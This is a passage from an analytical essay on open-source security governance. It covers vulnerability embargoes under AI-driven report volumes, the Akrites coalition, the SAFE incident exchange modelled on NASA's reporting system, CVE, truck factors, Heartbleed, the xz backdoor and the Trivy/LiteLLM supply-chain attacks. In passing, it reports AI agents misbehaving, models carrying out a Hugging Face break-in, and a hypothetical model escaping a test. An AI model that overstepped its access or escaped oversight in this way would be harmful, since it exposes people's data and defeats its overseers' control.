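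New efforts have appeared faster than MOSAIC could reasonably coordinate them. In the eight months after the April meeting, the Linux Foundation launched Appia and took in TRACE and the Open Secure AI Alliance, NVIDIA and Microsoft published their taxonomy, and Artificial Analysis launched two indexes. Several companies take part in many of these efforts. Microsoft, for instance, helped write the taxonomy and TRACE, belongs to Appia, and has a Platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation. Volunteers and small charities have trouble following even one of these bodies, while a company of Microsoft's size can take a proposal to whichever is most likely to accept it.

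Some rivalry is still worth keeping. A developer who thinks NVIDIA and Microsoft have defined a risk badly can point to OWASP's definition, and a buyer can compare two scores. If every organization adopted the same text, a mistake or hidden advantage in it would spread to all of them, much as Dual_EC passed from NIST's standard into government certificates and commercial products. MOSAIC would help outsiders most by publishing a comparison of the texts that shows where they conflict and who wrote each one. Its founders already share a GitHub site where they could do this. However, their first meeting was by invitation, under rules that forbid reporting who said what.

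## Who learns of flaws and incidents first

MOSAIC's meeting rules hide who said what. Open-source projects hold a more valuable secret when they know of a security flaw they haven't yet fixed. Until the flaw is disclosed, the few people who know about it can act on that knowledge while everyone else keeps running vulnerable software.

In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that let a malicious program steal other programs' data. The companies planned to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. Google, Amazon and Microsoft used the time to protect their cloud services, while many smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD were not told. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't warned the US government's computer emergency team either. The news came out six days early, after outsiders noticed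 unusual changes in the public Linux code.

Security researchers call an agreed period of secrecy like this an embargo. The companies included in this one could protect themselves first, choose the announcement date and prepare their account of what went wrong.

### From report to public notice

Most open-source projects handle flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. People used to call it "responsible disclosure", but OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* prefers "coordinated" because reporters and projects have their own interests and need to work together. Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made picture lets an attacker take over any program that uses a popular open-source image library. The usual steps are these:

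1. She reports the flaw privately to the library's maintainers. If she can't reach them, a coordinator such as CERT/CC in the United States or CIRCL in Luxembourg can act as a go-between.
2. The maintainers try to reproduce the problem and decide whether it is a security flaw or an ordinary bug.
3. They write and test a fix, sometimes with help from a few trusted outsiders.
4. They or the researcher warn the distributors, such as Debian and Red Hat, that package the library for other people, so that their versions are ready too.
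5. On the agreed date they publish the fix and a notice, usually with a CVE identifier, a standard number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
6. Users install the fix. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, so anyone slow to update is now in more danger than before.

The researcher's main power is that she can make the flaw public. CERT/CC makes the final decision about what it publishes on its own site, but it tells people who report flaws that they own their information and may disclose it whenever they like. Maintainers who ignore a report therefore risk having to respond in public. Maintainers also have power, because they decide whether a report counts as a security flaw and when a fix is ready.

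HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says the guide rejects both telling everyone about a flaw immediately and never telling anyone. Most projects set a time limit for disclosure, but they don't all count it from the same point.

| Group | Longest normal embargo | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME, a desktop for Linux | 30 days | When someone reports the flaw |
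| Linux kernel security team | 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases | When the release process for a finished fix begins |
| linux-distros, a private list for distributors | 14 days | When someone first posts the flaw to the list |

If a researcher told the kernel team and the distributors on the same day, the distributors' 14-day limit on secrecy could run out before the kernel had a fix. The kernel team therefore asks reporters not to contact the distributors until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The team's own rule limits only the delay after a fix is ready, so a flaw that nobody fixes can stay secret for much longer.

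In August, GNOME (2026) cut its 90-day limit on embargoes because of the growing number of AI-generated reports. Coopersmith (2026) explained in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that most GNOME maintainers who fix a flaw during the embargo do so in the first 30 days. The other 60 days therefore produced few fixes and gave other people more time to find the flaw. One person, Michael Catanzaro, enforced GNOME's deadlines. He planned to stop tracking new reports on 1 November, according to *GNOME's Security Might Be in Peril as Lone Tracker Goes Off* (It's FOSS).

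### Why secrets last less long

AI models that find flaws have made it harder to keep those flaws secret, because they produce more reports than maintainers can handle in private and make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August it was receiving roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Many early AI reports were worthless, and because of them the project behind cURL, a data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports in January. Since the spring, maintainers have also received large numbers of genuine reports.

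In May, Linus Torvalds complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept sending the same flaws to the kernel's private security list. He proposed making every security bug found by AI public. Tarreau (2026), a kernel developer, had a reservation but expected such a rule to help the security team a lot. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people who find a bug with AI's help to treat it as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. It also tells them to hold back the code that triggers the bug unless a maintainer asks for it privately. Outsiders therefore learn that the bug exists without getting a ready-made attack, though a capable model may be able to write one from the description.

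An embargo can fail even if nobody breaks a promise. In the spring, Hyunwoo Kim told the kernel's security team about a serious problem he called Dirty Frag. Another researcher independently reported one of the underlying flaws nine hours after Kim did. Developers then put a fix into the public code without labelling it as a security fix, and a well-known researcher posted a link to the change. Someone calling himself _SiCk, who had no inside information, saw it, worked out the flaw and published a working attack on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, thinks hundreds or even thousands of people examine public changes this way.

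Jericho also argues that each additional company in an embargo makes a leak more likely. If each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, and the chances are independent, two companies will keep it 98 per cent of the time, 20 will keep it 82 per cent of the time, and 100 only 37 per cent. A flaw in the Linux kernel can easily affect 100 companies.

A similar calculation shows why flaws are more likely to stay secret under short embargoes. Suppose someone else takes *m* days on average to find a flaw, and is equally likely to find it on each day that it remains unfound. The chance that the flaw stays secret through an embargo of *t* days is then e^(−*t*/*m*). If *m* is 90, that chance is 37 per cent for a 90-day embargo and 72 per cent for a 30-day one. If AI reduces *m* to ten, it falls to 5 per cent for 30 days and is only about half for seven. These averages are invented, and real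 flaws vary a lot. But if AI speeds up discovery that much, an embargo limit that was sensible two years ago will mostly give people a false sense of security.

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, wrote that flaws found by language models "are not secret", so treating them as secret may only delay the fixes. A developer replied that once the easy flaws are gone, finding real ones takes someone who knows the project well and can guide the model. The evidence that others can easily find the same flaws is also mixed. The security company Aisle reported that all eight smaller models it tested detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, but Aisle had already isolated the relevant code for them. Finding a flaw in a page of code is much easier than finding one in an operating system. Corbet is probably right about flaws that a standard scan finds, but not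 about all the others.

Some maintainers have tried a third approach, publishing the fix at once without any hint that it concerns security. Tarreau said he already did this. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian objected that distributors then miss fixes they ought to pass on. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, suggested in the same exchange, not entirely seriously, that distributors could soon follow the reports that projects must send the EU under its Cyber Resilience Act (Greg KH, 2026). Another participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* pointed out that manufacturers' reporting duties began in September 2026, earlier than Kroah-Hartman had thought. But those duties cover flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the reports go to authorities, so they won't give Debian a public list of security fixes published this way.

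### Akrites and its members

The Linux Foundation has chosen more secrecy, at least until a fix is ready. On 25 June it launched Akrites, a shared team that receives reports about critical open-source software and helps to fix it (Linux Foundation, 2026). The founders include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Citi and JPMorganChase. In Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, they point out that when dozens of companies scan the same library and each files a report, they overwhelm its maintainers. They also call an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package "in effect, a weapon", and say that every additional party that knows about one raises the risk of a leak.

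Every report to Akrites starts at TLP:RED, which limits it to the team assigned to the case, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. TLP, the Traffic Light Protocol, is a common set of labels for how far people may share information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* reserves red for individual recipients, so an engineer on the case can't pass the report to colleagues at her own company.

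Francis Perron, who directs the response team, wrote on oss-security, a public mailing list, that the team then checks that a flaw is real, removes duplicates and prepares a patch before disclosing the flaw. Perron (2026) said Akrites would try to involve maintainers early in developing fixes, and would use the reporting procedures that larger projects already have. A maintainer who first hears about a flaw when the patch arrives has less work to do, but also less chance to say that the patch is wrong or that the "flaw" is intended behaviour.

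*Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member contributes between one and ten engineers and pays a fee for one of three tiers, each with different benefits. Companies that profit from open-source software are the obvious candidates to fund this work, but they also supply people who see the flaws first. Under the red label, an engineer may not tell her employer about a flaw, but she still knows about it when she returns to her ordinary job.

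A larger advantage could come later in the process. The founders promise to help operators of critical infrastructure secure their systems before attackers can exploit a flaw, and they want to measure success by how many systems have the patch, which is a better measure than the number of notices published. But if keeping that promise means warning some operators early, Akrites has to decide who counts as critical. JPMorganChase and Citi are founders, and both run systems that a country can't easily do without. A small clinic may use the same library and have no route to an early warning. Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* reports that Akrites has procedures for communicating with affected organisations before disclosure. Akrites should publish its criteria for early warnings and state whether higher-tier members ever get them sooner.

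By August, the project had received thousands of reports, and its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30 per cent were duplicates. This estimate supports the founders' complaint about wasted effort. It also supports Corbet's argument, because each duplicate means that at least two people knew about the same flaw. Robinson expected the platform to start accepting automated reports in September. The platform extends VINCE, which CERT/CC built in 2020, and Akrites plans to release its version as open source, so others could run a rival service with the same tools. Robinson did not say how many fixes had been completed, which would be the best measure of whether the project works.

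### The maintainer of last resort

If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish a fix itself. This plan provoked the sharpest criticism from other developers. Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, had heard that Akrites would take over projects that didn't fix flaws fast enough. In a message that Perez (2026) quoted on oss-security, Schwartz accused the Linux Foundation of preparing to fork projects instead of paying the exhausted volunteers who run them.

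Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, correctly replied that the text of the announcement covers only packages with no active maintainer. Pipping (2026) pointed out that its scope then depends on what "active" means, and asked how many weeks without a fix or other work would make a maintainer inactive. Greg KH (2026), who wasn't speaking for Akrites, suggested that an Alpha-Omega article on abandoned software might explain the method.

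Shepherd (2026) raised a different problem: a maintainer who stops responding keeps all rights to the project's name. If Akrites has to use another name, programs that automatically download the original won't get the fix until their developers switch. If a package registry gives Akrites the original name, those programs will automatically get the fix and anything else Akrites publishes under it.

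I think the plan is better than leaving a known flaw open if a package has been abandoned, but Akrites might also take control from a volunteer who has just been ill for two months. It could reduce that danger by publishing its test for inactivity, giving public notice before it steps in, and returning control to a maintainer who comes back.

Another subscriber, Albert Veli, worried that Akrites would duplicate the work of the distributors' private list. Perron answered that Akrites covers the earlier stages and is working out how to connect with the list. But at least four other coalitions announced similar efforts within about two months, and in July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a planned clearinghouse for flaws that involves the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury and the Department of Defense. If several of these bodies have details of the same unpatched flaw, they create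 the risk that Akrites' founders warned about. The Defense Department also has an interest in attacking other countries' systems, so foreign maintainers have some reason to ask who inside the US government can read their reports.

### SAFE and the reporting of incidents

Outside researchers are often the first to learn of a flaw, but the first to learn of an incident is usually the company whose agent misbehaved or the company it attacked. Either company may prefer not to disclose it. The public knew about the Hugging Face break-in for five days before OpenAI disclosed whose models had carried it out.

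SAFE, the exchange that the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August, is meant to make companies share what they know about security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. They would report through a confidential channel, according to SiliconANGLE, and the alliance would analyse the reports and notify the parties concerned. Under the draft's timetable, a company that discovers on a Friday that its agent has probably exposed customers' data would have to tell those customers by Monday and the exchange by Thursday. It would then have 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security concerns, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

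Under the timetable, customers and fellow members are told before the public, which is reasonable for the first few days, while the company is still fixing the flaw. But the company also judges when an exposure has become "credible", and the security exception could make the delay much longer than 30 days. Someone who isn't a customer, such as a patient whose hospital records an agent has copied, would depend on the hospital to pass on the warning.

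Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the draft invites AI developers, companies that use AI, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers". Companies will probably report more freely if a regulator doesn't run the exchange. But an observer can't order a company to report or release a finding that the members would rather keep private. This puts the public in a weak position, since most people rely on governments to represent them. The independent governance that the draft calls for could partly make up for this weakness if the independent members can publish findings over a company's objection.

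### What protected the pilots

The Linux Foundation presents NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for SAFE. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

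The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots and sells nothing to airlines. The FAA pays for most of the system but receives the reports only after NASA has removed identifying details.

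Pilots also get legal protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can normally avoid the penalty, even if the FAA learns of it in another way, as long as the violation wasn't deliberate and the pilot hasn't broken another rule in the previous five years. NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

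SAFE has no equivalent of this protection. The Linux Foundation promises confidentiality and a focus on learning instead of blame, but only within existing legal and regulatory obligations, which a private group can't change. A company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible, because a customer who sues could demand its report to the exchange. Only legislators or regulators could offer a waiver like the FAA's, and they would have reason to ask for something in return, such as complete and prompt reports.

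Removing names from reports would also work less well for AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models, while the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report about a new model that escaped from a test would be easy to trace even without a name. NASA's system also takes reports from individuals, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, without their employers' permission. SAFE's timetable binds member organisations. An engineer who thinks her company has misjudged an incident needs her own way to report it, and adding one would bring the draft much closer to the NASA system it is modelled on.

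The Linux Foundation describes the NASA system as analysing flight accidents, which is a significant mistake because the system excludes them. A separate government agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, can legally demand evidence, and publishes its findings. Aviation can keep its system for near misses confidential because it also has a public one for crashes. SAFE would handle both kinds of event, although the break-ins that prompted it, mentioned in SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*, were closer to crashes.

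### One list for the whole world

Once a flaw is public, defenders need to know they are talking about the same one. Since 1999, the CVE programme has given flaws identifiers such as CVE-2018-5390. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* defines a CVE as the standard identifier and record for a specific, publicly disclosed flaw. Scanners, suppliers' notices and government orders to install patches use these identifiers, and anyone can read the list for free.

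MITRE, a non-profit contractor, runs the CVE programme with money from the US government. Hundreds of organisations can assign CVE numbers to software flaws, including many suppliers, which usually number the flaws in their own products. This spreads the work, but it also lets a supplier influence how many flaws it seems to have. A company that rarely assigned numbers would look safer than one that assigned many. The Linux kernel's developers number almost any bug that might affect security, so a dangerous flaw is easy to miss among the rest.

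On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. If the programme had stopped, existing records would have remained available, but new flaws might have had no common name. Users worldwide depended on the US government to renew the contract, which CISA extended by 11 months at the last minute.

Rivals appeared within weeks. Some CVE board members set up a CVE Foundation, hoping to move the programme to a non-profit with several funders. CIRCL, whose *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* describes it as a trusted intermediary between reporters and suppliers, launched GCVE, a system in which approved organisations issue numbers without a central body. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May 2025. GCVE can include existing CVE numbers in its own, which limits confusion, but two systems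 may still give a new flaw different numbers until someone connects the records.

CVE continued after the 11-month extension ended in March 2026, and in May it issued two numbers for Dirty Frag. It isn't working well, though. Jericho, who has no confidence in the way CVE works, calls it the only such system most of the world has. He also wrote that the US National Vulnerability Database had recently given up on enrichment, the work of adding details such as severity to CVE records. A small organisation that relied on those free details now has to add them itself or buy them from a company.

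Akrites has more funders than CVE, but it depends on their continued agreement. Its start-up money came from Alpha-Omega, and its engineers come from its members. If several large members left in the same year, it would keep its secret reports of flaws but lose many of the people fixing them. It should write a plan for handing unfinished cases back to maintainers before a contract or a budget runs out.

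### What each side accepts

Supporters and critics of embargoes disagree less about time limits than they appear to. The kernel developers, who often call for openness, allow a finished fix to be kept secret for a week, and GNOME allows a month from the report. Akrites' founders want confidentiality until a fix exists, but they give no maximum in their letter. A limit with one extension, as in the kernel's rules, would suit most flaws. For flaws that an ordinary AI scan can find, I would set an initial limit of days, since attackers can run the same scan.

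There is less agreement about independent oversight, which SAFE's draft asks for. Akrites promises that maintainers will stay in control of fixes, but that doesn't let outsiders check who received early warnings. The Rust Foundation is the only non-profit among the founding members that joined the Linux Foundation. To check who was warned, an independent observer would need only the names of the organisations Akrites had told and the dates, not the technical details of the flaw.

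The openness camp also keeps secrets. The kernel's security team keeps reports and discussions confidential "in perpetuity", even after the fix is public, unless the reporter agrees to release them. This encourages people to report flaws, but it prevents historians and users from checking whether the team handled them well. Openwall, which runs the distributors' list, does better by publishing a log of when each report arrived, when it became public and how many days the embargo lasted. Akrites could publish the same kind of log after each fix and add the organisations that knew in advance. Attackers would gain little from it by then, and a clinic that had to wait for the public notice could see which banks knew earlier.

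## When everyone depends on one project

The clinic and the banks may all run the same library, and that library may have only one maintainer. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a useful package can spread to millions of machines without extra work from its author. But someone still has to answer questions, review changes, fix flaws and publish releases. An open licence doesn't oblige users to help, and many don't know they have the package because it came with something else they installed.

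### Counting the people a project can't lose

The truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose sudden departure would put a project in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it from projects' public histories. They first worked out who knows each file well enough to maintain it, by giving every developer who has changed the file a score:

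score = 3.293 + 1.098*F* + 0.164*D* − 0.321 ln(1 + *A*)

*F* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not, *D* is the number of changes she has made to it, and *A* is the number made by others. Anyone who scores at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the top score counts as an author. Suppose she created a file and has changed it 10 times, while a colleague has changed it 20 times. She scores about 5.1 and he scores about 5.8, so both are authors.

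A greedy algorithm then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. For example, if a project has 100 files with one author each, A might have written 40, B 25, C 20 and D 15. Removing A leaves 40 per cent of the files without an author, and removing B as well raises this to 65 per cent, so the truck factor is 2.

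Avelino and colleagues applied this method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was 1 in 45 of them and 2 in another 42, so about 65 per cent depended on just one or two people. Linux scored 57, even without its hardware drivers. The score depends heavily on which files are counted, though. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, scored 250 with the thousands of short installation recipes that its users contribute, and 2 without them.

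When the researchers asked developers about the estimates, those from 30 projects at least partly agreed that losing the people named would cause trouble. Those from 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. PocketHub, an app for using GitHub on Android phones, almost stopped developing after GitHub gave it up, because a GitHub employee had been the main author of 78 per cent of its files. But a sister project of Homebrew carried on after losing its main author, helped by good documentation and people willing to teach newcomers. In a larger study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino and other researchers found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their key developers, and that new developers had revived 128 of them. A project with a low truck factor is therefore at risk, but it may survive losing its key developers.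 Akrites now offers to act as maintainer of last resort for critical packages.

AI-generated code may make truck factor estimates too optimistic. The method assumes that people understand the code they submit, but a developer who submits a thousand lines from a model may know little about them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how such code affects estimates of expertise and of the truck factor.

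The truck factor also doesn't measure how many people rely on a project. Researchers at Harvard and the Linux Foundation have tried to measure that with censuses based on security companies' scans of the software that other companies use. After preliminary results in 2020, the Linux Foundation (2022) published a list of more than 1,000 of the most widely used application libraries. Just 136 developers had written over 80 per cent of the code added to the top 50 packages in one dataset, an average of fewer than three per package. In a further census in December 2024, 40 per cent of the leading projects examined outside npm relied on one or two developers for over 80 per cent of their changes.

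These censuses mainly cover libraries that developers build into applications. Components that come with the operating system can be just as critical without ranking high, and two such components caused the best-known security scares.

### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections between browsers and websites. In 2012 it gained a feature with a missing check, which let an outsider read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and private keys. The flaw became public as Heartbleed on 7 April 2014, after Google and then the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it independently. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed 24 to 55 per cent of the popular sites that used this kind of encryption.

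Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, described the project's situation in an essay reproduced by Zeus News. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. The developers earned most of their income from consulting at $250 an hour, and they had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Walden writes that OpenSSL had no full-time developers, while Marquess counted one, Stephen Henson. The two accounts fit together because Henson had no other job but lived on contract work. In the week after Heartbleed, about 200 people gave roughly $9,000, enough to pay one developer for 36 hours at the consulting rate.

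Marquess thought the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for it. Later that April, 12 technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund at the Linux Foundation, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, according to Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security*. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that the pledges had reached $5.4 million by the end of May. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and donations paid for two more developers. The fund also brought the team together for its first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

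The money took months to affect the code. Walden found that major changes began in February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed, because the team first had to recruit people and agree on rules for releases, coding style and security. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month as before and had found and fixed 91 flaws.

People reported 66 flaws in OpenSSL in the sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. Walden concludes that few known flaws may just mean that nobody is looking, so the increase doesn't show that OpenSSL was getting worse. The study covers a single project that received money, publicity and new volunteers at about the same time, so it can't separate their effects. But it shows that a neglected project can recover without changing owners.

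### How a stranger earned trust at xz

XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools, comes with most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years when, in late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. The following spring, other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let someone else help. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023, Jia Tan could accept changes and publish releases.

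In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz with a hidden back door that could give its owner control of many Linux servers. It had already reached test versions of Debian and Fedora when Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a Debian machine were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March that he first suspected Debian's copy and then found that the problem came from xz itself. Distributors went back to older versions within days, before the back door had reached most servers. Collin regained control of the project and removed the back door. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

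Part of the back door existed only in the release files that Jia Tan prepared for distributors, so someone who carefully read every line of the project's public code would have missed it. The right to inspect software therefore protects users only if they can also check that a release matches the code it supposedly came from. Freund found the back door by investigating odd behaviour, and one that slowed logins less might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

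The truck factor is misleading here because a second active maintainer would normally make a project like xz safer, and Jia Tan looked like one. Rules based on merit wouldn't have helped much either. Jia Tan worked for over a year before gaining control of releases, while Security Insights requires only six months of work from would-be maintainers. Votes from several organisations would be a better safeguard, but a project run by one tired volunteer can't hold such a vote. Collin needed help from someone with a known employer and no hidden purpose, and nobody was paying for that.

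### Trivy and LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. Its owner, Aqua Security, also sells a commercial version. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build their software, often in the same place they keep the passwords for publishing it. An attacker who controls Trivy can therefore reach the projects that run it.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a configuration mistake in late February to steal a key to Trivy's release system. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its passwords and keys, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the ones it had missed to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' passwords. They also redirected 76 of its GitHub add-on's 77 version labels to malicious code, so projects set to use an old, trusted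 version got the malicious code instead.

Aqua writes that the Trivy team found and contained the attack in about three hours, but in the same report it treats the GitHub add-on as unsafe for about twelve. Other people had to react quickly too. A small number of Apache Software Foundation projects used the add-on, and the foundation posted a notice, *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), on 20 March. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published more bad versions.

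Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial product. It builds that product separately and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review. This is sensible engineering, but it means that users of the free version run each release first, which helps protect paying customers if something goes wrong.

The attack apparently also reached LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs use hundreds of AI models through one interface. On 24 March someone uploaded two malicious versions, also built to steal passwords, to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Users reported them on GitHub, and Coopersmith (2026) forwarded the warning to the oss-security list the same day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. Some people at risk had never chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as one of their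 components.

LiteLLM's founders described three contributing causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM ran every step of its build process in one shared environment, kept long-lived publishing passwords there, and installed Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. The founders think a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a routine scan and gave the attackers those passwords. The dates are consistent with this, since the compromised Trivy release came out five days earlier. In late March this was still a working explanation, and LiteLLM had hired Google's Mandiant team to confirm it.

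Accounts also differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, while an alert from England's health service, NHS England (2026), reports that PyPI blocked the packages after three hours. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the library within a window of more than five hours to check their systems, which is the safer advice whichever account is right.

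LiteLLM has since separated its build steps and begun to replace its permanent passwords with temporary ones. It also plans to wait before installing new versions of other people's software, so that someone has time to notice a bad one. Waiting would have protected it from the bad Trivy release. But waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers can now use AI to quickly work out a flaw from its fix. If everyone waits, fewer people will be running the new version and noticing problems. A short delay for ordinary updates and none for security fixes is a reasonable compromise, although an attacker can label a bad release as a security fix.

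Both Trivy and LiteLLM belong to companies with paid staff, so their problems didn't come from a shortage of volunteers. A company can pay people to manage passwords properly, but that doesn't guarantee they will, and one mistake in a widely used project can expose thousands of others.

### More reports than people

AI models that find flaws have given the same few people much more work. By August, OpenSSL was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month. If each took two hours to check, that was 140 hours a month, nearly a full-time job, before anyone wrote a fix. A worthless report can take as long to check as a real one, because models write convincing descriptions of flaws that don't exist.

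The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) suggests that the tools create work in ordinary companies too. AI coding tools made security development 17 per cent faster, but false alarms from scanning tools increased workloads by 30 per cent. Three in five teams shipped code faster than they could review it for security. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them isn't the net effect.

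According to AWS, some projects have responded by setting rules for AI submissions, and others have stopped taking outside contributions entirely. The xz case gives projects another reason to distrust newcomers. Refusing outside contributions saves time now, but the project may lose its next maintainer, since many maintainers start out as strangers who send in a small fix. If the project has only one maintainer, its truck factor is 1, and it has no obvious way to raise that number without accepting outside contributions.

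### What $12.5 million buys

The AI companies' main response so far has been to join other technology companies in giving $12.5 million through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March. AWS contributed $2.5 million of this. The $12.5 million is a large sum for open-source security. Alpha-Omega had an annual budget of over $7 million, and by March it had awarded over 70 grants worth more than $20 million.

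The grants are modest compared with the amount of software that needs attention. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the grants would pay for about 62 engineers for one year. Marquess thought OpenSSL alone needed at least six, so the money could staff about ten similar projects for a year. Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser spoke of helping "hundreds of thousands of projects". Dividing the money among just 100,000 projects would give each one $125.

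Alpha-Omega therefore has to choose, and one choice was to pay for people who serve many maintainers at once. According to the Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*, part of the money funds a full-time engineer who filters out false reports of flaws before they reach maintainers and helps write fixes. The foundation chose Jacob Finkelman, who has worked on Rust's package manager since 2018. Hiring someone the community already knows avoids the problem that xz had. Organisations behind PHP and Drupal, which many websites run on, received similar grants.

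Alpha-Omega also supports security audits. Woeste (2026), of the audit group OSTIF, lists recent audits of Requests and urllib3, which Python programs use to fetch web pages. Alpha-Omega paid for one of vLLM, which runs AI models. Audits are useful, but they add to what Woeste calls the "growing debt of reported vulnerabilities". Until maintainers catch up, additional money is probably better spent on someone like Finkelman.

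The Rust post lasts six months at first, and any extension depends partly on funding, but the reports will keep coming. When the Linux Foundation announced the grants, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project warned that money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams, though he praised OpenSSF's ability to help.

### Does the money buy influence?

Funding can clearly determine what maintainers work on. Marquess wrote that, with very few exceptions, OpenSSL's commercial contracts paid for specific results and not for reviewing code or managing releases. US defence agencies spent a decade paying for versions that met a government certification, and he thought this arguably harmed the code while taking scarce developers away from improving it. Customers could shape the project without interfering in its decisions, because the developers had few free hours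 beyond the work they were paid to do. The NSA's reported $10 million contract with RSA went further by including a choice of default, but RSA was a company selling a product, not an open-source project.

A shared fund weakens the link between one donor and one task. Still, under the Linux Foundation's (2014) plan for the Core Infrastructure Initiative, donors sat on the steering committee and outside experts such as Bruce Schneier only advised it. SecurityWeek reported that the fund's stated aim was for developers to keep working under their communities' own guidelines. OpenSSL's members seem to have done so, since they wrote the new policies themselves. Google contributed to the fund but also made its own fork of OpenSSL for Android and Chrome. This weakly suggests that its money had not bought the changes it wanted, though Google might have preferred its own version anyway.

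The 2026 donors have a more direct interest in the work they fund, because several of them sell the models that produce the reports. Finkelman's duties include handling reports from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so Anthropic is helping to pay for someone who deals with flaws its own project finds. This is fair, and better than leaving the work to volunteers. AWS used its announcement to promote its own AI products and argued that the models causing the problem can also solve it. That may be true, but a company selling those models would want maintainers to believe it. Maintainers might prefer a different solution, such as requiring companies to send a tested fix with every report, but they may be slower to demand it from the companies that pay their salaries.

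Outsiders also can't easily see who chooses the projects. Alpha-Omega has described its selection as based on expert opinion, the Harvard census and the work of an OpenSSF group on critical projects. Census data makes favouritism harder, because a donor can't easily move a preferred project up a list based on other companies' usage. But OpenSSF has since archived the group, so it is less clear whose opinions count.

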